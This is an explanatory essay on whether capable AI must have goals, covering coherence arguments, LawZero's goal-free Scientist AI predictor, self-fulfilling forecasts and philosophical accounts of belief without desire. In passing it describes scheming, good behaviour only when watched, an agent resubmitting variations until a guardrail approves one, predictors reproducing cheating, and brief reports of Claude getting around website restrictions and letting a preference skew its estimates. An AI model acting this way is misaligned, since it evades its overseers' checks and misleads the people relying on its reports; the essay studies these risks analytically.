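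This is a good reason for anyone who bets to have probabilities that add up to 1. But the loss comes from buying the tickets, and a program that only prints forecasts doesn't buy any. A reasoner also doesn't need to search for consistent probabilities, since Bayes' rule produces them directly.

Coherence arguments can apply to the choices of an agent that acts on such forecasts. That is no reason to expect its memory or inference to have preferences, since a system can optimize even if its parts don't. *Instrumental Convergence?* asks a similar question about whole systems, which is why an intelligent machine couldn't play chess, write emails and direct air traffic without wanting anything. Coherence arguments can't rule this out, because they apply only to systems that already have preferences.

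### Risks that don't require a maximizer

Some arguments for worrying about AI don't depend on these theorems. If developers reward an agent for results, it may learn to pursue results, including some that nobody intended. It could do this even if its preferences were incomplete or changed from day to day. *AI agents have contextual utility functions* argues that AI agents' values depend on their context, and that training for good performance doesn't select for single-minded agents. If that is right, an agent may be less likely to spend years working toward one harmful goal. But an agent that cares about a task only until it is finished could still break into a computer system to finish it.

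In the report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith distinguishes clean from messy goal-directedness. In a clean system, the goal is separate from the knowledge and reasoning that serve it, so if the goal were replaced, they would serve the new one. In a messy system, goals, habits and skills are mixed together. Humans are fairly messy. A bond trader, for example, may do better with learned rules of thumb than by reasoning through every trade, even though the same rules would fail in the cryptocurrency market. Carlsmith thinks messy systems can still seek power, as humans do, but lists an excessive focus on expected utility maximizers as one of the main ways discussions of AI alignment could be misguided.

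Messiness does make some risks less likely, such as scheming, which Carlsmith uses to mean behaving well during training in order to gain power later. A schemer's good behaviour can't be pure habit, because the schemer must be ready to abandon it when it has a chance to gain power. Carlsmith suspects that this takes cleaner goal-directedness than being helpful does.

A schemer's real values could also interfere with its work. Carlsmith imagines two equally able people applying for a job on a factory farm. One is an animal-rights advocate who plans to donate the wages to animal charities, and the other just loves the work. The advocate would probably do the job worse, since compassion affects how they handle the animals as well as what they want the money for.

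*On Goal-Models* (Ngo, 2026) proposes thinking of an intelligent agent's goal as a model of how it wants the world to be, instead of as a utility function. A utility function assigns a number to every possible world, usually based on a few simple features. A goal-model is much more detailed but works best when the agent is already close to its goal. For example, an architect may have a detailed idea of a cathedral and see what would bring the building closer to it, but have no answer when asked to choose between a 60% chance of one imperfect cathedral and a 40% chance of another. The architect may still complete the cathedral despite having incomplete preferences.

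Ngo connects this to Demski's idea of control. A rocket corrects its course without calculating how bad a miss in each direction would be. A student who hopes to run a large company is too far from that goal to steer toward it this way, and has to select a plan first. Ngo describes the proposal as still inchoate, and it doesn't yet cover how an agent settles conflicts between different parts of its goal.

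A commenter on Ngo's post describes the decision transformer, a simple system that already works somewhat like this. It learns to predict the moves in recorded games, then chooses its own move by predicting what a player who goes on to win would do. It has no utility function, and it doesn't reliably choose the move most likely to win. Suppose players in the records made a bold move 100 times and won 50 of those games, and made a careful move 20 times and won 18. The bold move came before 50 of the 68 wins, so the system will choose it 74% of the time, even though the careful move wins 90% of the time and the bold one 50%. A more capable system of this kind could pursue a harmful result quite effectively without maximizing its chance of getting it.

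### Claims that lose support

Coherence arguments only weakly support the claim that any sufficiently intelligent system will become an agent with goals, no matter how people build it. They also don't show that a system will discard rules against particular actions as it becomes more rational, because a perfectly consistent agent can care about how it acts as well as about outcomes. It might still discard the rules for other reasons, such as training that taught it to follow them only when someone was watching.

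People sometimes argue that maximizing a utility function that is even slightly wrong would be catastrophic. Shah replies that this depends on the error. If a utility function over histories mistakenly gives the highest score to a history in which somebody stubs a toe, maximizing it won't be catastrophic. An error about something more fundamental, such as whether it matters to people that their experiences are real, could be disastrous in a system that pursues its goal everywhere it can.

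Omohundro's prediction that a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off also depends on what the robot maximizes. A robot that maximizes the number of games it wins has a reason to stay on, but one that only selects the best move in the current position has no reason to resist being switched off after that move.

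## Predictors designed to have no goals

If a chess program can select strong moves without having any reason to resist shutdown, a far more capable system might have no goals at all. It could know a great deal about chemistry, markets and people, and output only probabilities.

### Language models as simulators

In 2022, *Simulators* made this case about GPT-3 and other models trained only to predict text. The post compares such a model to the laws of physics. The same laws apply to a falling rock and a person running for a bus, but only the person has a goal. Similarly, a model can continue a story about a smuggler by working out which border guards to bribe, but getting across the border is the smuggler's goal, not the model's. The post calls the model a simulator and the characters simulacra.

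The same model would just as readily continue a story about a customs officer hunting the smuggler, or end the story with an arrest because stories often end that way. *Simulators* makes the general claim that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals, at any level of skill up to the limit of the model's own ability. It calls this the prediction orthogonality thesis.

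Pre-training also gives a model no direct incentive to influence what it reads next. The training program supplies the next token regardless of what the model predicted, so the only way to lower the loss is to predict better. This account fits current chatbots less well than it fit GPT-3, because developers now add reinforcement learning. It also applies only to models that have learned the objective their developers trained them on.

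*FAQ*, a later post, calls a system "goal agnostic" if it has no preferences about the world except those its input brings out. A system can meet this condition and still be dangerous. For example, a machine with a two-position switch might do nothing in one position and try to cause as much harm as possible in the other. The machine as a whole would have no fixed preference about the world. The post's definition therefore also requires that a randomly chosen input almost never produces a dangerous agent. The post compares a language model to a switch with $10^{500}$ positions, only one of which is harmful. This is less reassuring in practice because people don't choose prompts at random. They look for prompts that get results, and a few look for harmful ones.

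### The Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio hopes to build a predictor with no goals. He launched the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero is still developing its system, the Scientist AI. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that if developers can make AI honest, they can make it safe.

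*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into three components, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions available to a system. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning. LawZero aims for high intelligence with few affordances and very little goal-directedness, since a system without goals has no reason to use its abilities toward any particular outcome.

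On this account, a system is goal-directed if it favours one outcome over another when all else is equal. A classifier trained with the logarithmic score has no goal, but one that gives double weight to one class does. Likewise, the forecaster who announced a 0.63 chance of rain has no goal, but the one who counted rainy-day errors double and announced 0.77 does, even though she has no more stake in the weather. Any departure from plain accuracy therefore counts as a goal under this test, even a harmless one.

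Critics also argue that a classifier can become part of an agent without any change to the classifier itself. For example, if someone connects a program that only rates chess moves to a board and always plays the top-rated move, the result is a chess-playing agent.

### Marking facts and claims

People write with purposes, and much of what they write is false, so a model trained to imitate their text may pick up both. LawZero's remedy is to rewrite each training record either as a fact or as something that someone said. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reserves the first format for direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements. Other records name a source and a date. For example, the false claim "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" becomes a true record that the Flat Earth Society's website stated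 this in 2025. Even "Hello!", which is neither true nor false, becomes a true record that somebody said hello.

The system then has to explain why people made a claim, and one explanation it must always consider is that the claim is true. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that a bridge is unsafe. An engineer would report it as unsafe 90% of the time if it is and 10% of the time if it isn't, so a report from the engineer that it is unsafe raises the probability to 0.27/0.34, or 0.79. A thousand posts from a campaigner who would call the bridge unsafe either way leave the probability at 0.3. A model trained to imitate text could become more likely to call the bridge unsafe with every post.

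Users could then ask whether the bridge is unsafe, instead of asking what someone would say about it. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio expects that such a system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie. This depends on the factual format keeping its meaning on subjects where the data contain few verified facts, such as people's motives. Bengio and colleagues treat that as an assumption for experiments to test.

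### Keeping consequences out of training

Suppose a company releases two economic forecasting systems and keeps the one whose forecasts come true more often. That system may have won because investors acted on its forecasts. If the company repeats this many times, it will end up with a system that is good at moving markets, even though it selected only for accuracy.

Bengio and colleagues require that nothing in training rewards, ranks or selects a predictor for what happens after people see its answers, a property LawZero calls consequence invariance. Training uses a fixed set of records from before the system's release. The predictor can still learn to answer questions about consequences, including those of publishing its own forecasts.

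Formally, if we can relabel the possible futures without changing the past or any prior probability, a consequence-invariant predictor must give matching answers before and after the relabelling. In one of the paper's examples, a counter moves left or right one step at a time along a number line. The chance that it moves right equals the predictor's forecast, as long as the forecast is between 0.25 and 0.75. Any forecast in that range is correct, so a predictor could steer the counter toward +10 and still be perfectly accurate. It would forecast 0.75 whenever the counter is below 10 and 0.25 whenever it is above.

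Left and right are mirror images here, so invariance requires that

$$Q(\text{right at } z) = 1 - Q(\text{right at } -z)$$

A predictor that forecasts 0.75 at +5 must forecast 0.25 at −5, which pushes the counter away from +10, so it can't steer toward +10 from both places. But it can steer toward 0, because forecasting 0.25 at +5 and 0.75 at −5 satisfies the equation. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this exception and that the protection is only as strong as the symmetries in a given situation.

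### What the safety argument proves

Training might still produce a harmful predictor by accident, so the planned system has a guardrail. Before releasing an answer, the surrounding code uses the predictor to estimate how much the answer would raise the odds of some specified harm, and withholds it if the increase is too large. If the chance of harm is 0.5% without the answer and 1% with it, the answer roughly doubles the odds. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even with this guardrail, its answers together raise the odds of harm beyond a set limit.

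They sort all possible predictors into bands according to how far their answers are from the exact Bayesian posterior. Their main theorem then says that, at any point in training,

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C \times R$$

$R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the weights are still random, and $C$ is the most that training can multiply the share within a band. If $R$ is one in a billion and $C$ is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million.

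The proof just averages over the bands, and Bengio and colleagues describe the theorem as algebraic once $C$ is assumed to be finite. How reassuring the theorem is depends on the sizes of $C$ and $R$, which nobody can compute directly.

Bengio and colleagues expect $R$ to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. Suppose the predictor is the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and serious harm requires it to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of 100 users. If each mistake has a probability of 0.01 and the mistakes are independent, the probability of all 10,000 is $10^{-20{,}000}$. They offer this calculation only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the same weights produce all of a network's answers, so its mistakes tend to occur together. If a single misconception with a probability of 0.01 caused all 10,000 mistakes, the probability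 of all of them would be 0.01.

They expect $C$ to be small because nothing in training favors the dangerous predictors. Researchers could test both expectations by searching for dangerous predictors among networks with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

The theorem also measures harm by the Bayesian posterior, not by what actually happens, so a predictor that recommends a toxic chemical can count as safe if the training records contain no hint that it is toxic. Even for an ideal predictor, the wider safety case has to assume that the approved answers together stay within the limit, because checking them one at a time doesn't guarantee it. If 100 answers each raise the odds of harm by 10% and the effects multiply, the odds rise nearly 14,000-fold. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) adds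 that the argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the predictor.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Emily's beliefs about the children affected where they went, and a trusted AI system's forecasts could affect much more. Suppose such a system publishes the probability that a bank will fail. If the forecast is below 50%, customers leave their money in the bank, and the bank has a 5% chance of failing. If it is 50% or more, they withdraw their money, and the chance is 99%. Forecasts of 5% and 99% would both be correct. But the expected squared error is 0.0475 for the first and 0.0099 for the second, so a system that chose forecasts to minimize this error would announce 99% and probably cause the bank to fail.

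The Scientist AI's predictor wouldn't make this choice. It would answer conditional questions, such as how likely the bank is to fail if the system publishes 5%. A forecast $q$ is consistent if

$$q = Q(\text{failure} \mid \text{the system publishes } q)$$

Separate code then chooses among the consistent forecasts. Bengio and colleagues want it to use explicit criteria that people can audit, such as picking the forecast that leads to less harm, which here is 5%. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as publishing the least certain forecast. That also gives 5% here, because 99% is closer to certainty. But a rule that ignores consequences can still have a large effect on them. If the consistent forecasts were 5% and 40%, publishing the less certain one would make the bank eight times as likely to fail.

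Sometimes no forecast is consistent with the probability that results from publishing it. Suppose a town has an 80% chance of flooding, but if the published forecast is 50% or higher, people build defences and the chance falls to 10%. Bengio and colleagues say the code can publish the forecast with the smallest discrepancy. A forecast just under 50% is wrong by about 30 percentage points and a forecast of 50% is wrong by 40, so this rule would leave the town undefended, and here too somebody has to decide what the forecast is for.

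Critics of an earlier version of the Scientist AI objected that if it made predictions as though nobody would read them, it would describe a slightly different world from the real one. The conditional questions address this objection, but Fornasiere and colleagues say getting accurate answers to them is still an open problem. The system will publish only one forecast about the bank, so nobody will find out what effect the others would have had.

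### Predicting what an agent would do

To predict a chess engine's next move, a predictor may have to search through moves itself, but it would compare them only to get the prediction right. If the engine always misses a certain trap, the best prediction is that the engine will fall into it. If someone replaces the engine with one that tries to lose, the predictor will predict bad moves.

A predictor with no goals can still give dangerous answers. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of a user who asks what an expert chemist would do in the user's position to make LSD. An accurate prediction would be a recipe. They suggest that the public version should refuse questions about how agents would behave, and that a second copy of the system could help filter out harmful questions. It may be hard to decide which questions are about agents' behavior, since prices, elections and epidemics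 also depend on what people will do.

### Asking for success

Decision transformers use such predictions as actions. In training, each recorded move comes with the total reward the player went on to collect, so a user can get good play by entering a high reward. Developers can do something similar with a language model by labelling its training text as good or bad and starting every prompt with the "good" label.

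The probability of each move is proportional to how often players made it, multiplied by how often it led to success:

$$P(a \mid \text{success}) \propto P(a)\,P(\text{success} \mid a)$$

This is why the decision transformer described earlier usually chose the bold move, with 50 wins in 100 games, over the careful one, with 18 in 20. If we instead ask for the move of a player who would win ten games in a row with it, the careful move gets a weight of $20 \times 0.9^{10}$, or about 7, and the bold one gets $100 \times 0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1. The system then chooses the careful move 99% of the time. So a predictor can come close to maximizing when asked for a rare enough success.

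Rare successes can also come from cheating. Suppose that 1% of recorded attempts at a very hard task involve cheating and always succeed, while honest attempts succeed 1% of the time. About half of the successes then involve cheating, so a system that predicts successful attempts will cheat about half the time.

*FAQ* argues that conditioning is still safer than maximizing. A predictor asked for superhuman chess draws on everything else it has learned about how people play, whereas a program that minimized its chance of losing by any means might do a lot of damage. This argument seems right for requests close to the training data, but it is less reassuring for requests for results that no honest player in the data ever achieved.

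### A predictor in a loop

Suppose a few lines of code use the predictor to estimate how likely each of ten actions is to achieve some goal, then carry out the most likely one. The whole system is then an optimizer, like the chatbot that sends the best of 16 replies. Bengio and colleagues accept that such a system may be an agent even if its predictor isn't. They see an advantage in having the goal in the code, where people could read it. But *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts that the project would run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI.

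| System | Does it compare candidates? | Does it represent the standard inside? | Does the output follow when the standard changes? | Is the standard about the world or about accuracy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model after pre-training only | Not usually, but it may search in order to predict someone who searches | No | Only after retraining | Accuracy |
| Scientist AI's predictor, as planned | It weighs explanations but averages over them | No | Only after retraining | Accuracy |
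| Decision transformer | No | Yes, as the requested reward | Yes, within the range of its training data | The world, as specified in the input |
| Predictor in a loop that takes the best action | Yes, in the surrounding code | Yes, in the surrounding code | Yes | The world |

LawZero's first planned use is more limited. The predictor would serve only as a guardrail that vetoes actions proposed by another AI system. But that system may submit variations of a rejected action until one is approved. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 1,000, and the system submits 1,000 variations with independent chances of approval, the probability that at least one gets through is 63%. A guardrail's accuracy on ordinary questions is therefore a poor guide to how well it would stop an agent that keeps trying.

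### Separating prediction from planning

Some alignment researchers think prediction and planning are very different kinds of mental work. Others reply that this is true only for an agent with a few possible actions, because an agent making a plan with many parts must predict its own choices.

Suppose someone planning a blog post must decide whether to write it for Alice or for Bob, and whether to include a certain idea. A post for Alice is worth 10 with the idea and 2 without it, while a post for Bob is worth 4 with the idea and 8 without it. A writer who predicts a 70% chance of including the idea expects 7.6 from writing for Alice and 5.2 from writing for Bob, so they choose Alice and then have reason to include the idea. A writer who predicts a 30% chance expects 4.4 and 6.8, so they choose Bob and leave the idea out. Each prediction helps to make itself true, like the forecasts about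 the bank.

The writer can avoid this by predicting how good each combination would be, without predicting which one they will choose. With two decisions there are four combinations, and the best is a post for Alice that includes the idea. With 40 yes-or-no decisions there are far too many combinations to check, so any real planner has to guess how most of the decisions will turn out while working on the rest. Critics of the separation add that this gets no easier for a more intelligent system, because its own choices are also harder to predict.

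This is a good argument that planners need predictions about themselves, but it doesn't show that their goals have to affect their other predictions. The writer can treat "I'll include the idea" as a working assumption and drop it later, while keeping an honest estimate of how many people will read the post. People who let their hopes influence such estimates tend to avoid thinking about bad outcomes, which leaves them unprepared. Claude made a similar mistake when a preference about donations affected its estimate of the number of spots on giraffes.

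The Scientist AI doesn't entirely escape the problem, because a second component has to choose which hypotheses and arguments to propose to the predictor. Fornasiere and colleagues say this component needn't be neutral because the predictor will judge its proposals impartially, but that may be too optimistic. If the component proposed only reassuring explanations for a strange noise in an engine, the system could underestimate the danger even if the predictor assessed each explanation impartially.

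### Competition from agents

Even if LawZero's design works, companies may prefer agents, which can run experiments, look things up and finish a job without a person approving each step. The Scientist AI's predictor has no goal that would lead it to do any of this. If two theories fit the data equally well, it averages their predictions, and a person or another system has to decide whether to run an experiment to distinguish them.

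Bengio and colleagues answer that the whole system can still search databases, run code and gather information, as long as separate, audited code directs these activities. Any learned component's choice of tools would have to count as successful only if it improved the system's predictions. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, the plan is to use the Scientist AI as a guardrail in the near term and to build agents from it later. Bengio would put those agents' goals in code that people can inspect.

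Another reason for optimism, according to *FAQ*, is that strict maximizers often make bad products. They tend to exploit gaps in their instructions, and users notice this long before the system is powerful enough to be dangerous. But this gives companies a reason to avoid badly specified goals, not agents. A company could sell an agent that follows instructions well even if the agent's predictions aren't separated from its goals.

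Cost may matter more. LawZero can reuse much of the technology behind existing models, but its predictor is designed to start from random weights instead of from an existing language model. Wiblin reports that training a full-scale version this way would be expensive, and that LawZero has raised about $35 million.

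## Whether a mind needs goals

If the Scientist AI's predictor gave a bridge a 0.79 chance of being unsafe, most people would say that it believed the bridge was probably unsafe. Some philosophers would object that a system that wants nothing can't believe anything, because believing something partly consists in how one would act to get what one wants. Others identify beliefs by what they track and how they are used in reasoning, so on their view a mind could have beliefs without desires.

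### Belief and desire as a pair

Functionalists define a mental state by its typical causes and effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) lists four such relations that philosophers often treat as characteristic of belief. Someone who believes that the river has flooded, and that the bridge closes when it floods, typically comes to believe that the bridge is closed. Looking at a red shirt in good light typically causes the belief that it is red. People typically come to intend an action if they believe it would bring about something they want, and they typically say what they believe when speaking sincerely. Only the link to intention is stated in terms of desire. A functionalist who insists on that link will deny that a system without desires has beliefs, but one who requires only most of the list may not.

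Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, look for patterns in observable behaviour. Dennett holds that a system has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour simply and fairly accurately by assuming that it acts rationally on beliefs and desires, and if predicting it from its physics or design would be much harder. If Heddy boards up her windows and stocks up on food, her belief that a hurricane may be coming explains this only together with her desire to protect her house and have enough to eat. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) quotes Robert Stalnaker's definitions of belief and desire, each of which refers to the other. For Stalnaker, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it and one's other beliefs were true. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about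 if one's beliefs were true.

In the umbrella example from decision theory, someone with the original utilities will take the umbrella if they think rain is more than 50% likely, so an observer who sees them take it learns something about their beliefs. But if the person has no desires, and so values every outcome equally, both options have the same expected utility at any probability of rain, and an observer can't tell from their choice what weather they expect.

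A forecast alone doesn't show what a forecaster believes, because different combinations of beliefs and goals can produce the same number. A forecaster who announces a 0.63 chance of rain could believe that rain is 63% likely and want a low squared error, or could equally believe that rain is 46% likely and count squared errors on rainy days double. An interpretationist can still say that a pure predictor has beliefs, but has to add that it wants to answer accurately. This desire is minimal, since it is the same in every conversation and includes no preference about the weather. Attributing it may also be unnecessary for a small network that computes tomorrow's temperature, because its output is already easy to predict from its design. For a predictor with billions of weights, "it knows about bridges and tries to answer correctly" is far more practical than a description of its design.

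### Belief as tracking

Representationalists start from what is inside the system. For Jerry Fodor, believing something means having an internal representation of it that plays the right role in one's thinking. For Fred Dretske, a state represents a feature of the world if its function is to track that feature. Some marine bacteria contain magnets that guide them down toward low-oxygen water, and Dretske would say that the magnets represent the direction of safety. He wouldn't say that the bacteria have beliefs, because beliefs require many such systems working together, acquired partly by learning and ready to guide behaviour.

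Goldstein and Levinstein's main example of representation in a language model is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that Li and colleagues trained to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. Probes could read from its internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers altered this activity to represent a different board, the network's predictions changed to match that board. It also did equally well on games that began with an opening move the researchers had left out of its training. Its training rewarded only predicting the next move, so it learned to track the board without any incentive to win.

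Fodor and Dretske don't completely separate belief from desire, however. On Fodor's account, representations must be available for working out how to get what one wants, and on Dretske's, they must be ready to guide behaviour. But a representation can be available without being used, so it could be suitable for serving desires that its owner doesn't have.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose more specific conditions for a language model to have beliefs. Its representations should be generally accurate, they should fit together and work across different subjects, and the model should use them to produce its output. A pure predictor could meet all four conditions without having any goals.

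### The Weather Watchers

Galen Strawson's book *Mental Reality* describes intelligent creatures called the Weather Watchers, who live rooted to the ground. They watch the sky, form expectations about the weather and hope for sun, but they can't act and aren't disposed to behave in any way. Strawson thinks such creatures are conceivable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), he also thinks they would desire the things that would please them.

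A paralysed person would be a less convincing example than the Weather Watchers. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, points out that such a person is still an agent, frustrated partly because their dispositions don't lead to action. One might argue that the Weather Watchers have such dispositions too, since they would walk somewhere sunnier if they had legs and could use them. Strawson rules this out by denying that the conditions that trigger a thing's dispositions can include turning it into an agent. Without that rule, a heap of the chemicals in Milligan's body would be disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, because it would do so if someone assembled it into Milligan.

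An interpretationist who relies on observable behaviour has none to interpret in the Weather Watchers, and must deny either that they have beliefs or that the story makes sense. In *Dispositionalism vs. Representationalism* (2022), Eric Schwitzgebel says that believing there is beer in the fridge means being disposed to go to the fridge if one wants a beer, but also to be surprised if there isn't any. On this account, a Weather Watcher who would be surprised by rain could believe that it will stay dry.

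The Weather Watchers have beliefs without acting on them, but they still have wishes, so they don't show that belief can exist without desire. Suppose another race sees the same clouds and expects the same rain, but no weather pleases or disappoints them, and they don't care whether their expectations are right. They can still infer from a dark cloud that it will rain, be surprised when it doesn't, and expect rain less confidently the next time.

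It is harder to say why the indifferent watchers believe it will rain rather than just imagine it. We can usually tell whether people believe a flood is coming or are only imagining one by whether they go upstairs. The watchers never go anywhere, but we can still tell belief from imagination by how each responds to evidence. An expectation of rain fades if the sky clears, whereas an imaginary storm can carry on. Michael Smith's causal account uses the same difference to separate beliefs from desires. This difference is a good reason to think that belief doesn't require desire, although creatures without desires would need something else to determine which questions they think about. A predictor's users can do that by asking it questions.

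Strawson wouldn't extend this conclusion to software that has no experiences. In *‘Mental’*, a chapter of the same book, he holds that only beings capable of experience have mental properties. On this view, a machine that gives kind answers to personal questions isn't kind, because there is no subject of experience to be kind. If that is right, a predictor without experience believes nothing, whether or not it has goals, even if its internal processes closely resemble a person's. Strawson presents this view as an intuition, not an argument.

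### What philosophers make of language models

Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that language models represent the world, but leave open whether the models have the dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. In a later version of the paper, they add that questions about representation mainly concern the language model, while questions about action mainly concern the chatbot built on it.

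One reason to doubt that a language model has goals is that it only produces text. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that we would readily attribute beliefs and desires to a person who could act only by writing. They also cite experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. An early version of ChatGPT offered more as proposer if it had previously played the responder. The doubt is weaker now that models work as agents, as Claude did when it got around restrictions on real websites.

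A more serious problem is that small changes in wording can make a model behave very differently, so it is hard to see its outputs as pursuing one goal. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation may create a separate agent, one with the goal of winning at chess and another with the goal of writing a good poem. Or a model may always aim to please the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe. But almost any reply could please somebody, so the second suggestion explains little unless we can predict what the model would do to please a particular user. The first fits better with the finding that models' preferences don't fully carry over from one task to another.

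Lederman and Mahowald (2024) discuss a different kind of evidence, which comes from new names. If a language model invents a name for something and goes on using it, no earlier author can have given the name its meaning. This is a problem for a sceptic who compares the model to a library, which contains meaningful text but doesn't mean anything by it. An interpretationist could explain the name's meaning by saying that the model intended to name the thing.

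Murray Shanahan and colleagues prefer to describe chatbots as playing characters. Suppose a chatbot has said only that it is a retired sailor. An honest sailor and a boastful liar would both fit the conversation so far, and running the model twice from that point might produce one of each. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) therefore describes the model as maintaining a range of possible characters instead of being any one of them. We can use the sailor's beliefs and desires to predict what the chatbot will write without attributing them to the model. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), Shanahan treats a chatbot's professed desire for self-preservation as mere role play, but thinks that talk of belief becomes more legitimate as developers enhance such systems. The difference between playing a character with desires and having those desires matters less once a chatbot can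 affect the world, because a threatening email reaches its victim even if the chatbot was only playing a blackmailer.

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) respond to Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that representationalists have the easier task because researchers can see everything inside a model. Researchers often look for beliefs by training a probe to distinguish true statements from false ones. One such probe worked on affirmative statements but failed on negated ones. Even a probe that worked on both might be detecting what experts widely believe, which can be false.

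Friedman and Duede's main concern is that probes can't distinguish believing something from accepting it, which means treating it as true for practical purposes. An engineer may think a bridge is probably safe but close it anyway because a collapse would be terrible. Acceptance depends on the stakes, while belief should depend on the evidence. They therefore want researchers to vary both the stakes and the evidence and observe how models behave in many settings.

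A system can pass this test without having desires. A predictor would pass if its estimate changed with the inspection report but not with a user's description of what was at stake. Claude Opus 4.6 would fail on its giraffe estimates, which shifted with the donation at stake.

### When a predictor's outputs affect its inputs

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) questions whether a predictor will remain passive. It describes language models as unusual examples of active inference, the part of Friston's theory in which creatures act to make their predictions come true. Models already affect the world through the web pages they write and the plans users carry out. But in 2023 these effects mostly didn't return to the model as training data, and developers trained a new generation only about once a year. Kulveit and colleagues predict that if developers make this feedback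 loop faster and tighter, models will learn to change the world to match their predictions. On their account, a predictor could come to have something like desires without anyone adding a separate goal.

Their prediction seems too strong for ordinary pre-training, which gives a model no direct incentive to influence the text it reads next. To learn to do that, the model would need training that rewards its outputs for their later effects, as reinforcement learning can.

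### The same predictor inside an agent

In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss language agents, which combine a language model with code that stores goals, plans and observations as ordinary sentences. Most of the theories they consider imply that such agents can have beliefs and desires. Psychofunctionalism may be an exception, because it requires mental states to work as described by scientific psychology, and the internal workings of these agents are very different from those of humans.

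Applied to a predictor, the main accounts have these consequences:

| Account | The predictor on its own | The same predictor inside an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionalist, with a required link to intention | It has no beliefs | The agent has beliefs if the predictions guide what it does to get what it wants |
| Interpretationist | It has beliefs if "it wants to answer accurately" helps explain its output | The agent has beliefs and richer desires |
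| Representational | It has beliefs if its states track the world and play the right part in its reasoning | It has the same beliefs, and the agent adds desires |
| Strawson's | It has no beliefs unless it is capable of experience | The same |
| Role play | The characters it plays have beliefs and desires, but it doesn't | It becomes harder to separate playing an agent from being one |
| Active inference | It has expectations that work like beliefs | Some expectations may also work like desires |

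Suppose two agents use the same bridge predictor. One wants to protect drivers and closes the bridge, while the other wants to cause a disaster and sends a heavy lorry across it. Both act on the same estimate of 0.79, so an interpretationist would naturally say that they share a belief but have opposite desires. Installing the predictor in these agents didn't change it, which suggests that it already contained the belief.

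An interpretationist could reply that a map can also guide both a rescuer and a saboteur, yet nobody thinks a map has beliefs. But a map doesn't revise itself when an engineer's report arrives or infer anything from it. Dretske thought it was partly a matter of terminology how rich a creature's representations must be before we call them beliefs. People who agree on everything the predictor can do may still disagree about whether to call its estimate a belief.
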